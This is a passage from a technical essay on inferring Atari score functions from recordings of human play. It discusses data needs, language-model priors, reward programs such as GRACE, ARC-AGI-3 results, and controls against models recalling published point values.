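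The extra data may therefore improve a network less than the table suggests. In the table, 100 times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. If Atari clones followed the curve Yue and colleagues fitted to 3D games, the same increase would cut the excess loss to about a third, making the typical error in a Q-value difference only about 1.7 times smaller. The network could also learn rare choices poorly, because a choice that comes up once an hour affects about one frame in 216,000. Showing those frames more often during training would help, if the researcher can identify them without using the score.

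Very bad moves remain hard to evaluate even with the larger dataset. Even if every frame in 10,000 hours offered a move that loses 200 points, a player with β = 0.1 would make it only four or five times.

Collecting thousands of hours of play needn't be prohibitively expensive. Tsividis and colleagues paid at most $16 an hour. At that rate, 100 hours would cost up to $1,600 and 10,000 hours up to $160,000, before fees. The 10,000 hours could come from 40,000 beginners playing for 15 minutes each, or from 100 people playing for 100 hours each. The beginners would provide more examples of early mistakes, while the long-term players would reach later levels and show what they had learned to value there.

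People can record rare events much faster by starting from saved positions than by playing for more hours. If a choice comes up once every 100 hours, recording it 100 times takes about 10,000 hours of ordinary play, but only about 17 minutes if people start ten seconds before it. However, someone first has to find the event and save the positions.

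## Larger scale: pretrained models that guess the goal

Inferring the score function requires evidence beyond the moves, both to identify what a player believed and to distinguish the score function from its shaped versions. A pretrained model might provide this evidence because it has learned from a huge amount of text, and often pictures, and people have written a great deal about how games award points and why players do what they do. But people have also written down the score rules of Atari games, so a model can give the right answer without using the recordings.

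### Assumptions that come from text

Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal goals, later argued that language models offer a way around the problem. Stuart Russell had questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had himself tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs background knowledge about champions, prize money and children.

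Armstrong tried both cases on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Kasparov made the same slightly inferior queen move in both prompts, but in one he was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and in the other he was playing his daughter to encourage her. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game, and that in the second he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying chess. Armstrong's explanation is that models learn the assumptions people use to infer each other's goals from human text, which is full of them.

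None of this contradicts the theorem, which only rules out inferring goals without such assumptions. But the queen move was the same in both prompts, so the answers differed only because the descriptions of the situation did. The same could happen with Atari. A model that is told somebody is playing an arcade game for a bonus can answer "they want points" before seeing any moves. That answer rules out the possibility that the player is trying to lose, but a researcher can assume this without a language model.

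### What the assumptions add in Atari

A pretrained model should be more useful against potential shaping. Recordings of *Space Invaders* can't rule out a score function that inflates the points for each hit and then deducts a large amount at the end of the wave. They also can't show whether the points come when the player fires or when the shot lands. Anyone who knows arcade games would pick the right answer in both cases, because games usually award points when something visible happens, often in round numbers, and seldom deduct points for clearing a wave. A model that has learned these conventions can fill in the number that play leaves undetermined in each state. If a game did award points for firing, though, the model would get it wrong, and more recordings of ordinary play wouldn't correct it.

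Conventions help less with players' mistakes. In the hard-target game, an observer who assumes that the player knows the odds infers a value of 17 points instead of 100. Seventeen is an unusual value for a game, and after 10,000 choices the estimate is precise enough to rule out 20. The estimate is therefore some evidence that the player has the odds wrong if the model favors round numbers, but not if it only favors short rules.

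Letting the player's belief vary still doesn't recover the true value of 100, because the choices show only that the value multiplied by the believed chance is 5 points. A value of 20 fits with a belief of 25%, 50 fits with 10%, and 100 fits with 5%, which is what the player really believes. A model that gives more weight to roughly correct beliefs will infer 20, because 25% is the closest of the three to the true 30%.

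It would help to have evidence about what this particular player believed. Language models have an advantage over earlier IRL methods here because they can process text. For example, a language model could use the students' spoken recollections in the newest Atari dataset, which an ordinary reward network can't.

One reply to Armstrong proposed running the model in the opposite direction. Text that says "this person did X, so their goal was Y" is rare and often inaccurate, while descriptions of what people do are plentiful. So the model should predict behaviour from each possible goal, and Bayes' theorem then gives the goal:

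P(rule | play) ∝ P(play | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule) is how plausible the score rule is for a game of this kind. P(play | rule) is how likely a person who wanted those points would be to play this way, mistakes included. The language model would supply both. Its training data probably contain much more information about P(rule), since people who write about *Frostbite* seldom record which way they pushed the joystick at a given moment.

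Armstrong cautioned that a model can use the words for a goal correctly in text without connecting them to the right things in the world. In Atari, a description like "points for hitting the saucer" is only useful if something can identify the frames in which a shot hits the saucer.

### Rewards written as programs

Writing the reward as a short program makes that connection explicit. In much of this work the language model starts from a description of the goal, as the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains, and only has to translate it into code. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, removed the description and had the model work out the program from demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

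1. The language model receives some expert demonstrations and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. Each takes a state and returns a number.
2. A search program runs every candidate on the expert's states and on "negative" states, which at first come from random play. A candidate's fitness is high if it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the negative ones.
3. The language model receives the code of a candidate, some states that it valued wrongly and the values it gave them, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the fittest candidates and repeats this step.
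4. If necessary, an agent trains on the best candidate. Its games join the negative examples, and the search starts again.

The fitness formula reuses the discriminator D of adversarial IRL, with the program's output r in place of the reward network's:

Fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states

This measures how well a program separates two sets of states, which is a weaker requirement than matching a score function. Once a program has separated the sets, raising the values of the expert's states always improves its fitness, regardless of their true values. The search therefore doesn't favor 5 and 30 points over 100 and 100.

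The main tests used BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball or opening two doors. The demonstrations came from a program that solves the levels optimally. With eight demonstrations per level, the inferred programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on new recordings in all 20 levels, meaning they valued every expert state above every negative one. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the inferred rewards. The table compares their success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, which received 2,000 demonstrations per task.

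| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

This greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. But high accuracy in separating states doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform well. On the matching-door level, the inferred reward separated the states perfectly, yet the agent using it succeeded less than half as often as the agent using the true reward.

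The method also used information that Atari doesn't provide. A BabyAI level ends when the player succeeds, so only the last state of each demonstration counted as an expert state. The language model was given eight pictures of success and had to find what they had in common. An Atari game usually ends when the player runs out of lives, so most of the problem is finding the frames that show success.

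A second test used recordings of people using the clock app on Android phones, for example to set a timer, rather than playing games. The method received 8 to 12 demonstrations of each task, and accuracy again reached 1.0. The negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program could have told many of them apart from the demonstrations just by recognising the clock.

On four simulated robots, agents trained on the inferred rewards came fairly close to agents trained on the true ones, after about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. Relative to other methods, the approach did worst on the humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to reason over such lists, and name raw pixels as a major limitation. For Atari, the program would probably have to use object positions or console memory with the score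 removed.

An optional step makes the rewards easier to learn from but less accurate as a description of the score. If an agent learns poorly, the language model rewrites the reward function so that its output rises steadily over an expert's demonstration. The agent is then rewarded for progress, whereas the game's score changes only when a scoring event happens.

Nobody appears to have tried this approach on Atari, or on recordings of people playing any video game. A program is still the most promising format for an inferred score function, because a researcher could read it and check whether it awards 30 points for a top-row invader.

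#### Pictures compared with words

A model that processes both pictures and text can also act as the reward function itself. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, used CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a sentence. The agent received more reward the more closely the screen matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model they tried.

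The two simplest tasks are the most like games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the reward was highest when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, where the agent drives a car up a hill, the reward peaked at the top but guided the agent poorly on the way up until the researchers drew the scene with more realistic textures. Atari's flat blocks of colour could cause the same problem. The researchers wrote the sentence describing the goal, so these experiments test whether a model can recognise a goal described in words.

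### Recovering the goal of a language model

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, which are convenient demonstrators because researchers can know exactly what reward the models were trained on. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from what the models wrote.

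Their method compares the model's answers to the same prompt before and after this training. It learns a reward that scores the later answer higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order. The paper's summary reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the detailed results give 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Half the sentences in the test set were toxic, so guessing would score 50%.

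Those figures make the method look better at IRL than it is. Each round of training used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, so the labels had already sorted the examples by the quality the method was supposed to discover. Ranking Atari recordings by their hidden score has the same effect. Both recovered rewards also classified the sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so this accuracy measures agreement with people's labels more than agreement with the reward the models were trained on.

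The recovered reward did work for training. It lowered the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the true reward. The larger model's probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the recovered reward and 22.2% with the true reward, so even the true reward barely changed its behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saw the ambiguity that the theory predicts. Each of their sixty rounds of training produced a reward model, and they compared eight that classified about equally well. Some of the eight gave large penalties to toxic sentences, while others gave large rewards to harmless ones. They treat this variety as a strength because users can choose the model that suits their task. It would be a failure if the goal were to recover a score function, much like learning which events earn points but not how many.

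### Finding the goal by playing

Recent evidence about guessing goals in games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules nobody explains. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to find out what the actions do and what completes a level.

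Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of those people finished every level. A model's score for a level is the human action count divided by the model's, then squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from games that the developers couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra's score is for the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves.

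Astra also scored 99.9% on a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. OpenAI had described the effect of these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. It reached 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). If that run also preserved reasoning, the score is only a tenth of a point above its predecessor's.

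All of this tests inference from one's own play, not from watching people. An agent can test whether touching a blue block completes the level by touching it and checking whether the next level appears. In the Atari experiment, a program has to infer from watching a person touch the block whether they wanted to, without ever getting confirmation. The goals also differ, since an ARC-AGI-3 level has a position to reach, while a score function assigns different values to a list of events. ARC Prize also notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals.

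The results do weaken one doubt about the Atari experiment, namely whether a program could make sense of an unfamiliar game. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand. When it could also run code, it wrote programs to read the board, model the game and search for moves. In one maze game with moving guards, it checked its predictions against what happened next. Such programs could turn images into the object positions that a GRACE-style reward needs. An Atari screen is harder to convert because it has about eight times as many pixels as an ARC-AGI-3 grid has cells, and it changes up to 60 times a second whether or not the player acts.

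### Recalling the score rule

The original manual of an Atari game typically lists the points for each target. Fan sites repeat the list, and the public code of the Arcade Learning Environment shows how to read each game's score from the emulator's memory. A pretrained model's training data probably included some of this. If the model is given a recording of *Space Invaders* and reports the right points for each row, it may have recognised the invaders and reproduced the values from the manual. In that case, its answer would not show that the points can be inferred from human play.

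Models can recognise a source from very few clues. The earlier ARC puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the test prompt didn't name the puzzles or explain the code. The paper infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also describes a subtler problem, in which a developer generates millions of similar puzzles and trains on those, so that the model is familiar with the type of puzzle even when the details are new.

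Sapora and colleagues guarded against recall by building three BabyAI levels that no public source contained. Two of them are in the table above. One was so hard that even the agent with the true reward almost always failed, so we can learn little from it. In the matching-door level, GRACE did much worse than the true reward, although it kept up in the familiar levels shown. We would expect this if familiarity had helped, but one level isn't enough to separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

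The public Atari recordings are compromised too. *Atari-HEAD* has been available since 2019 and includes the reward for every frame, so a model could have trained on the rewards it is supposed to infer. A clean test needs new recordings and probably several of the following controls.

| Control | If the model recalls or guesses the rule | If the model learns from the players |
| --- | --- | --- |
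| Secretly altered points | It gives the published values | It gives values closer to the altered ones |
| A new game | It can only guess from how things look | It improves as it sees more play |
| Players paid under different rules | It gives every group the same rule | It gives the groups different rules |
| No human play | It does as well as before | It does worse |

#### Altered points

The researcher changes what some events are worth, tells the players but not the model, and pays them according to the new score. The players need time to practise, since some may know the original game. The copy for the model has no score display.

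The change to the scoring has to affect how people play. Reversing the values of the rows in *Space Invaders* might barely change play, because the lowest invader in a column usually shields those above it, and a player who clears the wave hits every invader anyway. Making the harmless saucer worth nothing would be better, since people should soon stop shooting at it. A model that still reports a large bonus for the saucer is relying on the manual rather than on how people played.

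#### New games

A pretrained model has no manual to recall for a sufficiently new game. In ARC-AGI-3's practical test of novelty, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The benchmark's games also contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. An experiment on score inference could copy these rules but would have to add events worth different numbers of points.

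The games must then stay private, because a program could otherwise score well by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* demonstrates this with one that gets 100% on all 25 public games. This is also a reason for caution about results on the public games, such as those in *Schema* (2026), which has an agent write programs to describe unknown environments.

Testing new games can be inexpensive. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. At that rate, 100 people could try one new game for about $1,300, though a useful dataset would need longer sessions.

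#### Different pay in the same game

Here all the players play the same game, but the researcher pays one group for points, a second for time alive, a third for saucers only and a fourth for clearing waves quickly. The model receives the recordings without the instructions and has to match each group to its rule. There are 24 possible matchings, so a random guess gets all four right about 4% of the time. Knowing the game's manual can't help, because it is the same for every group.

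This test keeps the context the same and lets only the play differ, the reverse of Armstrong's Kasparov example, where two prompts gave the same move in different contexts. It is easier than recovering a score function because the model chooses from a list. The researcher would also have to replace the normal score display with each player's earnings, or people might chase the points out of habit.

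The *CrowdPlay* recordings in which players had to follow a set behaviour are close to this design. But the recordings and their labels are public, so they would be better for practice than for the final test.

#### Hidden displays and disguised games

Masking the score stops a model from reading the answer off the screen, but the model can still recognise the game. In *Space Invaders*, the researcher can also redraw the invaders as plain shapes and change the colours in the model's copy. A capable model might still recognise the game from rows of shapes that move sideways and then down, so the disguise works best when the point values are changed too.

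#### A baseline without human play

The last control gives the same model the game but no human recordings, and asks it for the score rule. *Octax* (2025) similarly gives a language model the machine code of small arcade games, without any play to learn from, and asks for a function that returns the score. An Atari baseline should withhold the code, because it contains the score function, and let the model see screens and play for itself.

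The P. benchmark of 2022 already allowed the program to play without rewards. Given the ARC-AGI-3 results, a program might infer much of the score function without human recordings, by exploring the game, identifying the objects and guessing the points from convention. IRL should get credit only for what the recordings add. Suppose the model gives the correct rule, out of four candidates, a probability of 25% without the recordings and 90% with them. The recordings then contribute log₂(0.90 / 0.25), or about 1.8 of the 2 bits needed for certainty.

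Even that figure may overstate IRL's contribution. Human recordings show parts of the game that the model might not reach on its own, such as later waves, and the model could predict the point values of new objects from their appearance alone. A fairer baseline would include footage of the same waves from a program that plays without regard to points. Any improvement over that baseline would have to come from the players' choices.
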